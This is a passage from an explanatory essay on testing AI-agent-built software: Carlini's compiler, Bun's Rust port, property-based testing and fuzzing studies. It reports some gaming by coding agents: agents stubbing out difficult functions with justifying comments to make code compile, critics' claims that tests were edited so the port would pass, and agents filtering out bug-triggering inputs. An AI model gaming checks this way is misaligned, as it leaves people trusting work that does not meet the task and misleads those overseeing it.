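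Carlini solved this by bringing in GCC, an established compiler that can already build Linux. A compiler translates each of a C program's source files separately, and another program then links the results. Two compilers can therefore share the job if they follow the same conventions for how functions call one another.

The new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the test had found no fault in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If the kernel broke, the test recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. If the kernel then worked, the fault was in the files just switched to GCC, and if it still failed, at least one fault remained in the others. By repeating this, an agent could narrow the search to a few files and then look for the mistake in how the compiler had translated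 them.

Random selection also helped the agents work on different problems. Suppose that 20 of the kernel's files each expose a bug in the new compiler. If the new compiler compiles every file, all the agents start with the same broken kernel. If it instead compiles a random 5% of the files in each agent's test, each test includes one of the 20 on average, and different agents usually get different ones.

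This method eventually ran into pairs of files that worked separately but failed together. Carlini doesn't explain why, but one possible cause is the stack, a small fixed area of memory that functions share while they call one another. If a function in each file uses more of the stack than GCC's version would, there might be room for either one but not both.

Simple halving fails on such pairs. If the agents' compiler translates eight files and the kernel breaks only when files 2 and 7 are both among them, testing files 1 to 4 finds nothing, and neither does testing files 5 to 8. Delta debugging starts from the full set that fails and removes small groups from it. If GCC compiles files 3 and 4 instead, the kernel still breaks, so those two are irrelevant. The same happens with files 5 and 6, then with file 1 and with file 8, until only files 2 and 7 are left.

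The method needs no specification of the correct machine code, because the working kernel and GCC together serve as the reference for correct behavior. But it can only expose mistakes in code that runs during the test, because a wrongly translated function breaks nothing if it never runs.

By the end, the compiler could build a bootable version of Linux for three families of processor, along with FFmpeg, PostgreSQL, Redis and the game Doom. It needs no help from GCC with code for ARM or RISC-V, but it does for x86, the kind of processor found in most PCs. An x86 processor starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux limits the code for this phase to 32 KB. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 KB, so it calls GCC for that part, which Carlini describes as cheating. A test that checked only whether Linux builds and boots would still pass, and a person has to decide whether the workaround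 is acceptable.

The compiler also lacked a reliable assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a runnable program, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. It still couldn't compile some projects, and Carlini judged its Rust code reasonable but nowhere near expert quality. He tried hard to fix several of these limitations but didn't fully succeed, because new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked before.

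Carlini had given the same project to earlier models, including Opus 4.5, whose compiler passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. The early version of `make` had similarly passed its tests long before it worked in practice.

### Bun's port from Zig to Rust

An existing program is a more complete specification for agents than a manual. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator translated it from Zig to Rust. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Zig programmers manage memory by hand, and Bun leaked memory or crashed when its code freed memory too early, twice or not at all. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner, who now works at Anthropic, used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5 for the translation.

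Up to 64 agents at a time translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. The port took 11 days in May 2026 and added just over a million lines to the project. It would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The agents translated file by file and kept the old structure so that programmers who knew the Zig version could find their way around the Rust one.

The main check was Bun's own test suite. Its tests are written in TypeScript and run on Bun as a user's program would, so they work with either version. On Linux, the suite contains about 60,000 tests with 1.39 million assertions, each comparing an actual result with an expected one. Some tests use up all the machine's network connections or start about 10,000 processes. Sumner limited the tests' memory and processor time, but the machine still crashed several times.

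Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port into Bun's main code after every test passed on all six supported combinations of operating system and processor. He checked by hand that the tests were running, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

A test suite inherited from an earlier version treats the old behavior as correct. One of Bun's tests fed it a configuration file nested 25,000 levels deep and expected an error. The Rust version used less memory per level, so it read the file and failed the test. In a case like this, the right response may be to change the test. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news report from May, relays critics' claims that some tests had been altered so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner's statement about skipped and deleted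 tests doesn't address edited ones. To settle the matter, someone would have to check whether each edit was justified.

Sumner could not read a million-line change in the usual way, so he relied on AI reviewers and then checked their work. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection and then immediately freed the connection's memory. The library still needed that memory and would later have freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the error.

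Before the main run, Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model and tried them on three files. During the run, he read the agents' output for recurring problems. To review the port, he then checked whether the AI reviewers were catching differences and enforcing the rules, and read "a lot of the code" next to the Zig original.

When Sumner found a recurring problem, he changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing each instance by hand. At one point, agents told to make the code compile began replacing difficult functions with stubs and writing long comments to justify them. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he says the practice stopped within hours.

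Checking the reviewers in this way can support only a loose claim about the whole port. Suppose an engineer examines 300 randomly chosen changes from the 6,778 recorded in the port and finds no missed fault. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 1% of the changes (about 68) could still contain a fault that this engineer would recognize. Sumner doesn't say how much he read or how he chose it, so we can't make this calculation for Bun.

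### What the million assertions missed

Sumner's July 8 post lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the port. All had been fixed by then. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently.

One involved hot reloading, which updates a page in the browser while a programmer edits its code. A line in the Zig version did two things. It added a file to the list that Bun uses for hot reloading, and it asserted that the file had landed in the expected position. (An assertion inside a program stops it if a condition turns out to be false.) Simplified, the Zig line looked like this:

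`assert(add_file(...) == expected_position)`

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always evaluates whatever is in the parentheses. The agents translated it as:

`debug_assert!(add_file(...) == expected_position)`

Rust keeps a `debug_assert!` in debug builds, which programmers use while they work, but removes it from the release builds that users normally receive. The call that added the file was inside the check, so it was removed too, and hot reloading failed in release builds of some React projects.

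Each line looks reasonable, and two AI reviewers had supposedly checked every line. End-to-end tests on a debug build could not have exposed the fault. Tests on a release build would have exposed it only if one of them had edited a suitable React project and checked how the page updated. Testing the build that users will receive removes one difference between test conditions and real ones, but someone still has to think of testing with such a project.

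Another regression came from an agent's placeholder. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and the agent had set the size of each block to 64, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, but none did. The maximum number of names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Tests on small projects would never come near even the new limit.

After the merge, the Bun team added checks beyond those in the original suite. Agents carried out 11 rounds of security review, and the team began continuously fuzzing Bun's parsers, which read code and configuration files. By July, the team had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes for people to review.

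The team also offered the port as a preview, known as a canary release, before making it the standard version. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had been using the port since June 17, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. The programmer Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the version number of the unreleased Bun and the names of 563 Rust source files. This confirms that the port was in wide use but does not show whether it caused trouble.

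A better test came from Prisma, a database company whose hosting service pauses idle programs and later resumes them. In the Zig version of Bun, the pool of database connections still counted dead connections as live after a pause, so new queries waited forever without an error. This failure mattered to Prisma's engineers, so they had their own reason to try the port on it. Sumner quotes one of them as saying that the Rust version handled it perfectly. Prisma has since built a product on the port, so it isn't a neutral source.

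### The dispute over the test suite

Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), objected in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* the day after Sumner's post appeared. He asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be good enough for a million lines of "unreviewed slop" in Rust. He argues that projects get rid of bugs mainly by spending engineering time on them, whichever language they use.

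Kelley is right that the suite had missed many memory errors, and the 19 regressions show that it missed some translation errors too. But Sumner used the suite mainly to check that the new version behaved like the old one, and he counted on Rust's compiler to catch many of the memory errors. About 4% of the Rust code, however, is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler allows operations that it can't check. "Unreviewed" is also too strong, since agents reviewed the code and Sumner read parts of it, though he does not claim to have read it all.

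Kelley is not neutral. His post also describes a long personal and professional falling-out with Sumner, but his argument about the test suite doesn't depend on it.

AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port by pointing to Sumner's procedure, including the written translation rules and the trial on three files. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Sumner relied on a single prompt. A careful procedure makes mistakes less likely, but we can't infer from it how many the tests missed.

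Much of the public argument concerned fuzzing instead. Sumner had written that his team fuzzed the Zig version around the clock, but Kelley recalled the team saying on calls that they did no fuzzing. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, commenters said that Sumner had linked to a November 2025 change that added support for a fuzzer called Fuzzilli. One pointed out that both men could be right, because the calls seem to have ended around then. Others objected that adding support doesn't prove continuous use, and that the first bugs Sumner linked to dated from around April. Kelley originally called Sumner's claim "an outright fabrication" in his post, but removed the phrase when he revised it.

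The stable release took longer than Sumner had promised. In August, Piirainen complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that Bun had missed an announced release date of July 7 and several later ones. He counted more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. In the previous month, an automated account had made 15,800 changes to Bun's code, and Sumner had made 790. We can't tell from these figures whether the port had serious problems or the team was being careful, but they suggest that the close attention Sumner gave the port for 11 days would be hard to sustain.

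Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) announced the stable version in *Bun 1.4* on August 20. They had added 1,517 tests from the suite of Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. These tests are valuable because people outside the Bun project wrote them to define how Node.js should behave. The announcement also reports fixes for over 2,900 issues, and Sumner (2026) reports another 166 fixes in *Bun v1.4.3*, released on October 10. Neither total separates errors introduced by the port from older bugs, so we can't use them to update the figure of 19.

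### Selected cases with unusually good oracles

We can't tell from these reports how often agents succeed at large projects. A company that spent $165,000 on agents and got an unusable port would have little reason to report it. Carlini and Sumner both work for Anthropic, which sells the models they used, and both chose projects that would show what those models could do. Carlini's account is more useful than a simple success story because he also reports failures by earlier models.

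Shafique and colleagues, who are university researchers, chose their ten utilities because they had long used such programs in fuzzing research, and they reported on all ten. Their study therefore has less of a selection problem, but it too used only a Claude model. We can't tell from these three projects how other companies' models would have done.

All three also rebuilt something that already existed. The operator in the utilities study could run the original `make` and see what it did. Carlini had GCC and several published test suites for compilers. Sumner had the old version of Bun and tests written since he began the project in 2021. The 11 days of the port don't include the time spent writing those tests. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, concludes that a similar port needs an extremely robust test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code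 very well and a willingness to spend heavily on the model.

A team building something new usually has no earlier version to compare it with. The shop in the payment example has no reference program to show what should happen when a particular network fault occurs during a particular order. The team can still use property-based tests, which check a rule such as one charge per order and don't need a reference program.

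## Experiments with property-based testing

Claessen and Hughes introduced property-based testing in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell. Many other languages now have similar tools, including Hypothesis for Python, which most of the recent experiments use. *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) lists Amazon, Volvo and Stripe among the companies that have adopted the method.

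### From a rule to a minimal failure

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, illustrate the method with a faulty version of quicksort, a standard way to sort a list. Quicksort picks one number, puts the smaller numbers before it and the larger ones after it, and then sorts both groups in the same way. The faulty version drops any other number equal to the one it picked, so it turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. Testing this function takes four steps:

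1. The tester states a rule: the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the same numbers as the input.
2. The tester describes the valid inputs, here lists of whole numbers of any length. This description is the generator.
3. The tool draws inputs from the generator (Hypothesis draws 100 by default), runs the function on each one and checks the rule.
4. When an input breaks the rule, the tool shrinks it, which means deleting items and reducing numbers for as long as the failure remains. The list 17, −4, 88, 17 might shrink to 0, 0, which makes it obvious that repeated numbers cause the failure.

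The faulty function always returns its numbers in ascending order, so only the second half of the rule catches the error. That half is easy to leave out. *The Specification Spectrum*, an Imperial College London essay on AI-written code, includes a sample test that checks only the order, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

Most rules are of one of four kinds, and each can miss certain faults:

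| Kind of rule | Example | A fault that it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant (a condition that every result must meet) | A sorted list is in ascending order | The function always returns an empty list |
| Round trip | Saving a customer record and loading it again gives the same record | Saving and loading both use the wrong file format, so no other program can read the file |
| Agreement with a simpler model | A fast route planner finds a route as short as the best one found by a slow program that tries them all | The slow program contains the same mistake |
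| Relation between two runs | Adding a filter to a search never produces more results | The search never finds anything |

### Testing a sequence of operations

A shop's next action depends on earlier orders, unlike the output of a sorting function. To test such a system, the generator produces random sequences of operations, and the test runs each sequence on both the system and a simple model of it. For a key-value store, the model can be an ordinary dictionary in memory, and every read from the store must return what the dictionary contains. Hughes used this style in his industrial work with QuickCheck. The model gives the tester expected values that are independent of the program, as Canedo (2026) points out in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*.

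The double charge needs only a count. In simplified Python, the test looks like this:

```
@given(sequences_of_operations())
def test_one_charge_per_order(operations):
    shop, provider = start_simulation()
    for operation in operations:
        operation.run(shop, provider)
        for order in shop.orders:
            assert provider.charges_for(order) <= 1
```

The operations include purchases, lost replies, waits and retries. The test has to count charges in the provider's records, because the shop's records show a single sale. On the original code, the test would fail, and the failing case would shrink to one purchase with one lost reply.

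A shop that never charged anybody would also pass this test, so the tester should add a second rule that a purchase on a working network produces exactly one charge. Canedo required every set of property tests to include at least one rule requiring the program to do something, because a program that does too little can satisfy any number of prohibitions.

Now suppose that the programmers repair the shop by creating one idempotency key per order, and that the shop puts unanswered charges in a queue to retry later. The simulated provider discards keys after 24 hours, as Stripe may. The tool might find that this sequence breaks the rule:

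1. Place order A for $312.
2. Wait 2 hours.
3. Place order B for $75 and lose the provider's reply.
4. Place order C for $18.
5. Wait 61 hours.
6. Retry the charges in the queue.
7. Place order D for $9.

Order B ends up with two charges. To shrink the sequence by hand, we first delete steps 1 and 2 and run the rest. Order B still has two charges, so the failure doesn't depend on them. We can delete steps 4 and 7 for the same reason. Deleting any one of the remaining three steps makes the failure disappear. Without order B there is nothing to charge, without the wait the provider recognizes the key, and without the retry there is only one charge.

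We then reduce the numbers. The test still fails if the order is for $1. It fails with a wait of 30 hours but passes with 15, and further attempts show that 24 hours is the shortest wait that fails. The minimal failing test is therefore to place a $1 order, lose the reply, wait 24 hours and retry. A programmer can tell from the 24 hours to check the lifetime of the keys.

Shrinking works only if the same sequence always gives the same result, which a real network can't guarantee. In deterministic simulation, the program gets the time, its random numbers and all its network messages from a simulator. The simulator also drops messages and crashes machines, at times derived from one starting number, the seed. Running the same code with the same seed repeats the failure exactly. A simulated wait of 61 hours takes almost no time, so testers can cover years of operation in an afternoon. But the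 program must get everything from the simulator, since even one call to the computer's real clock can make a replay differ.

Simulation does not remove the model gap, because someone still has to read Stripe's guide and build the 24-hour limit into the simulation. If the simulated provider kept its keys forever, no sequence would break the rule.

### Results on small programs

Most experiments with AI-generated property tests use single functions. *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* (Holloway, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested short programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 had written for two standard sets of exercises. Of the programs that passed their unit tests, 2.8% to 15.3% failed a property test written by a language model. On one of the sets, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed a held-out test suite still failed. Which model wrote the property tests did not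 explain these rates.

A property test can fail even when the program is correct. Holloway and colleagues audited the failures by hand and found that 26% exposed bugs in the exercises' reference solutions.

*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compares property tests with ordinary tests, which check chosen examples. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds of test for 16 benchmark exercises whose published solutions had known bugs. Each kind caught 11 of the 16 bugs, and together they caught 13. Sixteen exercises are too few to show that either kind is better, and the solutions came from the benchmark rather than from a model.

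In two exercises, the range of inputs tested mattered more than the rule being checked. In one, a function computed Fibonacci numbers so slowly that it timed out on larger inputs. The property test checked only that the result was not negative, which would be true of almost any attempt, but it tried inputs up to 100 and hit the timeout. The example tests stopped at 35. In the other exercise, the property tests tried only numbers from 1 upward and missed a bug at zero and below, which the example tests caught.

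Tanaka and colleagues removed faulty tests before scoring, so the scores cover only the tests they kept. They discarded 7 of the 146 property tests and 48 of the 468 example tests, which means the model made mistakes less often when it wrote rules than when it worked out exact answers.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) measured how well the tests in 40 real projects detected small, deliberate changes to the code. On average, one property test caught about 50 times as many changes as one unit test, though this comparison favors property tests because each one runs many inputs. The unit tests caught far more changes in total because the projects had so many of them. According to Canedo, who cites the study's full figures, unit tests caught 1,365 of the 1,610 changes that any test detected, and property tests caught 467, so the property tests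 must have caught the 245 that the unit tests missed.

Running the tests for longer would have added little. Ravi and Coblenz found that 76% of the changes caught by property tests were caught within the first 20 inputs, and Canedo reports 96% within 350. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%. That limit doesn't apply to real use, because most generators are designed to produce unusual inputs.

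Finding harder bugs requires better generators of test inputs. Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and asked agents to find them by writing property tests from the documentation. A bug counted as found if a test failed with the bug in place and passed once it was removed. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83% of the bugs, and the weakest found 42%. Across eight models, agents found an average of 66% of the simplest bugs and 51% of those that took a sequence of calls or a comparison between runs to detect. These harder bugs are the most similar to faults in whole systems.

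Most of the failures that Jing and colleagues examined came from the generator. In 31% of cases, the agent had filtered out the inputs that triggered the bug, and in another 31%, the generator's range of values did not include them. An agent may filter out such inputs because doing so makes a puzzling test failure go away.

The instructions also greatly affected how many bugs the model found. When Jing and colleagues asked only for a failing test, Claude Opus 4.8 found 39% of the bugs, because it usually stopped after exposing one. When they told it to use Hypothesis and cover everything in the documentation, it found about 81%. A team that asks an agent to "test this program" may therefore get much less testing than the agent can do.

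None of these figures applies to the double charge. Jing and colleagues left out bugs that depend on the order of network messages or the state of a database, because the tests had to work without a simulated environment.

### An agent that hunts for bugs in existing software

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) let an agent choose its own targets and rules. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and worked through 933 modules from 100 Python packages. It read the code and documentation, wrote property tests and ran them. If it judged a failure to be a false alarm, it revised the test; otherwise, it wrote a bug report.

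The agent produced 984 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. Because the sample was small, the true share of valid reports could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The sample also left out the fifth of the reports that a model had ranked lowest, so the share for all 984 was probably lower. Under a stricter ranking, 18 of the 21 reports with full marks were valid.

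The maintainers merged three of the fixes from this work. One was for NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where rounding sometimes made a function return negative random numbers when it should return only non-negative ones. Maaz and colleagues estimate the cost at about $10 per valid bug, not including the reviewers' time.

*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most extensive test on larger systems. The researchers applied the same agent, now running on Claude Opus 5, to ten programs, including the PostgreSQL database, the compilers GCC and Clang, and the remote-login program OpenSSH. For six of the ten, a test had to run the whole program, for example by starting a database server and sending it a query. The researchers wrote the code that did this in about half an hour for each type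 of program, and the agent wrote the generators and rules.

One of the six was cronie, which runs jobs on a schedule. In its schedule files, `*/2` in the day-of-the-week field means every second day, starting on Sunday. The agent wrote a 92-line model based on the manual, generated random schedules and compared the model's times with those that cronie listed. For a period that began on a Sunday, cronie wrongly listed midnight on Monday as well. It didn't crash or report an error, so finding the fault required knowing what the times should be.

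Naziri and colleagues reported 180 bugs, of which 156 were wrong results and only 24 were crashes, hangs or unhandled errors. By the time of the paper, developers had confirmed 109 of the bugs, rejected 3 and not yet responded to the other 68. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new.

Heavy filtering partly explains the low number of rejections. In a separate sample of 30 raw failures, only 9 were real faults, and the others came from tests with wrong expectations. For the bug reports, a model first discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced every candidate they sent to developers. Without this filtering, developers would have received many false reports.

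Testing through the whole program also limits what a test can observe. Cronie's schedule files contain both settings and jobs. The manual explains how to tell them apart, but cronie doesn't show how it has interpreted a line. The agent got around this by writing a file with 1,000 settings, the most cronie allows, followed by the line in question. Cronie would then report an error only if it took that line for another setting. Naziri and colleagues suggest adding probes that expose a program's internal decisions, though they did not try this. A team building a new system with agents could require such probes from the start.

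These results leave questions open about software built by agents. All ten programs are established projects. Each test targeted one documented feature, so the study provides little evidence about faults that arise when features interact. The tests also did not simulate lost messages or crashed machines. Documentation was the source of 78% of the rules, but a newly built program may have little documentation beyond what the agent itself wrote.

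### A simulator whose tests moved with its faults

Canedo's study covers only one system, an air traffic control simulator already in use, but a coding agent wrote both the code and the property tests. The simulator's core generates all its random numbers from a seed, so a scenario can be replayed exactly.

During one session, an aircraft that was supposed to circle a particular point flew a perfectly shaped oval 8.5 nautical miles away from it. The property tests for these holding patterns had passed throughout. They checked only the order in which the aircraft flew the parts of the oval, not where the oval was, so more random inputs could not have exposed the error.

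Canedo then made 366 small changes to four modules to see which changes the tests would catch. The property tests caught three that the hand-written example tests missed, while the example tests caught 64 that the property tests missed. But the property tests caught 6 to 33 times as many changes per test.

Part of the explanation is an unusually direct common-mode error, in which the test got its expected answer from the code it was testing. One rule required the oval's width to be within 6% of twice the aircraft's turning radius. When Canedo reduced the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, the oval became 24% narrower, which should have broken the rule. But the test calculated the expected width from the aircraft's actual speed, using the simulator's own function, so the expected width also shrank by 24%.

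Canedo rewrote this rule to use published flight procedures, and the property tests then caught eight more of the 46 changes to that module. The example tests had already caught seven of those eight, so the two sets of tests together caught only one more change than before. The study covers one system by one author, so it doesn't show how common such rules are elsewhere. Any team can check for them by asking where each expected value comes from, or by planting a fault and seeing whether the test fails.

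### Deciding whether the code or the rule is wrong

A property test whose rule is too weak does more harm than one whose rule is too strict, because it passes and people rely on it. *Beyond Superficial Tests*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, warns that weak properties written by models give "a false sense of security", as the holding-pattern tests did. Keefer (2026), in *Extracting Reliable Software from Unreliable Machines*, a talk for the testing company Antithesis, calls property tests written by a language model "almost pure upside". On this view, the worst that can happen is that somebody wastes time on a violation of a rule that didn't need to hold, which is a fair description only of rules that are too strict.

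Keefer's example shows how hard it is to get a rule right. Keefer asked a model for a fast program to pack items into as few bins as possible, and got one that finds good packings but not always the best. The remedy was a rule that the program's answer must equal that of a trusted reference program. But this rule is too strict if both programs return the packing, as the model's first version did. Items of size 1, 2 and 3 fit into two bins of size 4 either as {1, 3} and {2} or as {1, 2} and {3}. A correct program could return one and the reference the other, and the test would fail. A better rule would compare the number of bins, and separately check that every item appears once and that no bin is too full. Keefer concedes that the examples in the talk were easy to specify and that how to handle messier software is an open question.

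Documentation doesn't always settle whether the code or the rule being tested is wrong. Maaz and colleagues' agent tested the rule that Easter falls on a Sunday and found that the Python library dateutil sometimes returned another day. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can give the date in the older Julian calendar, though they agreed it was confusing. The agent also reported that a dictionary-like object in the library requests did not behave like a dictionary. A maintainer had already explained in 2022 that it was never meant to. In both cases, the code broke a reasonable rule, but only the maintainers knew what they had intended.

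People can give a model some of this knowledge, but so far that has not been enough. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports an experiment on short AI-written programs in which models received inputs known to trigger faults and an explicit description of the correct behavior. Even then, the corrected tests caught at most about 30% of the faults, and someone still had to check the expected answers.

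## Experiments with fuzzing

Fuzzing mostly doesn't require anyone to decide what the right answer is, as a property-based test does, because a crash or a hang is a fault in almost any program. A fuzzer can therefore run unattended through millions of inputs, but it misses errors that don't cause a crash or a hang, such as charging a customer twice.

### How a fuzzer chooses inputs

Black-box fuzzing feeds a program random data without using any information about its code. This finds many careless mistakes, but random data rarely gets past a program's first check of its input. For example, if an image viewer reads only files that begin with four particular bytes, a random file has a one in 4.3 billion chance of being read.

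Coverage-guided fuzzing gets further by watching which parts of the program run:

1. A tester supplies a few valid inputs, called seeds.
2. A special compiler adds instructions to the program that record which blocks of code each input reaches.
3. The fuzzer mutates a seed, for example by flipping bits, deleting a piece or inserting a word from a dictionary of the program's commands, and runs the result.
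4. If the mutated input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed. Otherwise it throws the input away.

If the image viewer compares the four bytes one at a time, each correct byte takes the program slightly further, so the fuzzer keeps that byte and works on the next. Counting only the tries that change the right byte, the fuzzer needs about 256 to hit each correct value, or roughly 1,000 for all four.

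### Catching errors that don't crash

A C program that writes one byte past the end of a block of memory often keeps running normally. A sanitizer is a set of checks that the compiler adds to the program. One kind checks memory accesses, and another checks for operations that the language leaves undefined, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. The sanitizer reports the first violation, and the fuzzer can treat this report as a crash.

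*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary tests miss such errors even when they run the faulty code. The researchers collected short C++ programs written for programming contests by people and by three open-weight models, then reran the contests' public tests with sanitizers on. Among programs that passed every test, the sanitizers flagged 14 of 764 AI-written ones and 27 of 748 human-written ones. The lower AI rate doesn't mean the AI code is safer, because only 19% of the AI programs had passed every test, compared with 75% of the human ones. Across all programs that compiled, the sanitizers flagged 9.3% of the AI code and 2.6% of the human code. The models were much weaker than those behind current coding agents, so the useful result is about the tests rather than the models.

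Sanitizers detect violations of the language's rules, but not wrong answers. To catch those, a fuzzer needs something to compare the program's output with. In differential fuzzing, it gives the same input to two programs that should behave alike and reports any difference. Testers don't have to work out the correct answer beforehand, but they do have to make sure that each input has only one correct answer.

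### Random programs for C compilers

Compilers suit this method because several of them do the same job. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. A tester compiles the program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums. If two compilers agree and a third differs, the third is probably wrong.

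The hard part was generating programs with only one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior and 52 cases in which a compiler may choose between several behaviors. If a test program contained one of these, two correct compilers could produce different results. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding these behaviors.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, one version of GCC compiled a comparison so that 1 was evaluated as greater than 255.

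Adding random programs to the compilers' existing test suites barely increased how much compiler code the tests ran. The existing tests had already run most of the faulty code, but not with the combinations that made it fail. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that a test suite would find such bugs.

Differential fuzzing would miss a mistake that all the compilers share. Unlike Knight and Leveson, who found shared failures, Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggest that compilers translate programs into very different internal forms, and that most bugs arise in handling those forms. Two compilers written by the same language model might not differ as much.

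### Compilers written by agents

The C compiler that Carlini's agents built had already compiled Linux and PostgreSQL before it was independently fuzzed. Regehr (2026), whose research group created Csmith, took an interest after someone reported that the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs. It also mistranslated 5 of 101 programs from YARPGen, the group's newer generator, which predicts what each program should print.

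Regehr ran YARPGen repeatedly. He shrank each failing program, usually to a few lines, and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GCC and LLVM as references. After 11 repairs, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs found no mistranslation, and neither did a similar run with Csmith. By the 3/*n* rule, the repaired compiler mistranslates at most about one in 67,000 programs from either generator.

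Most of the bugs were mistakes that a programmer might make after reading the C standard carelessly, such as confusing signed and unsigned numbers when changing their size. Regehr doesn't think his group ever found one like this in GCC. He had thought the agents' compiler might be so specialized for its original tests that no modest set of repairs could make it work more generally. The 11 repairs are good evidence against that for the part of C that the generators cover. In 2011, Csmith did not generate strings, floating-point numbers or dynamic memory allocation, and Regehr expects that there are more basic bugs that the tools can't find. He didn't examine whether the repairs were well designed.

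The developers of jcc, another C compiler built by agents, fuzzed it themselves. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) reports how three revisions of jcc handled the same 100 Csmith programs, with the established compiler Clang as the reference. Repairs corrected all six mistranslations and 26 of 29 compilation failures with a common type of cause. Because the programs were reused for each revision, they had become development tests by the end, unlike the new programs in Regehr's overnight runs.

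Fuzzing can also check the assumptions behind a proof. Yang and colleagues fuzzed CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof of correctness, for six years of processor time and found no wrong translations in its latest development version. The errors they had found in earlier versions were all outside the proved parts.

*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) reports the same pattern in Axon, a compiler that a coding agent wrote and proved correct under human supervision. The proof relies on a formal model of what each processor instruction does. Rinard's system tested this model by generating random sequences of 6 to 32 instructions, running each sequence in the model and on a real processor, and comparing the results.

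Of the first 8,200 sequences, 82% exposed a defect. An agent traced all the failures to five defects and repaired them, and 4,600 new sequences then ran without a failure. Three of the defects were in unproved code that writes out the instructions as text, one was in the model, and one was in both. For example, the model reversed comparisons between negative floating-point numbers, so the proof was valid for a processor that behaves differently from the real one. A coding agent also wrote the fuzzer, so the fuzzer and the compiler may share some omissions.

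Axon also shows why the share of failing inputs is a poor measure of how many faults a program contains. One common fault can make most inputs fail, while a hundred rare ones may cause almost no failures. A better way to compare programs is to trace each failure to its cause and count the distinct causes.

### Ten Linux utilities under random input

Shafique and colleagues counted this way when they fuzzed their ten agent-built Linux utilities alongside the human-written originals. For the black-box part, they generated 4,280 test cases, from less than 1 KB to 100 MB in size. They supplied them as files, as ordinary input or through a simulated terminal, and randomly switched each of a set of command-line options on or off.

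They then used AFL++, a coverage-guided fuzzer, in two campaigns per utility. In one, AFL++ mutated the data and ran the utility without options. In the other, it mutated the options and kept the data fixed. Both versions of a utility got the same seeds and settings. The text viewer `less` had only black-box tests because it needs a terminal, which the AFL++ setup couldn't provide.

| Failures after tracing causes | Human-written | AI-written |
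|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 15 | 2 |
| Hangs | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 5 |
| Of these, in shared libraries | 6 | 3 |
| Of these, in the utility's own code | 13 | 2 |

Black-box fuzzing found 7 of the 17 crashes and AFL++ found the other 10, with no overlap. The older black-box method is therefore still worth running, although three of its seven crashes were in `less`, which AFL++ was not run on.

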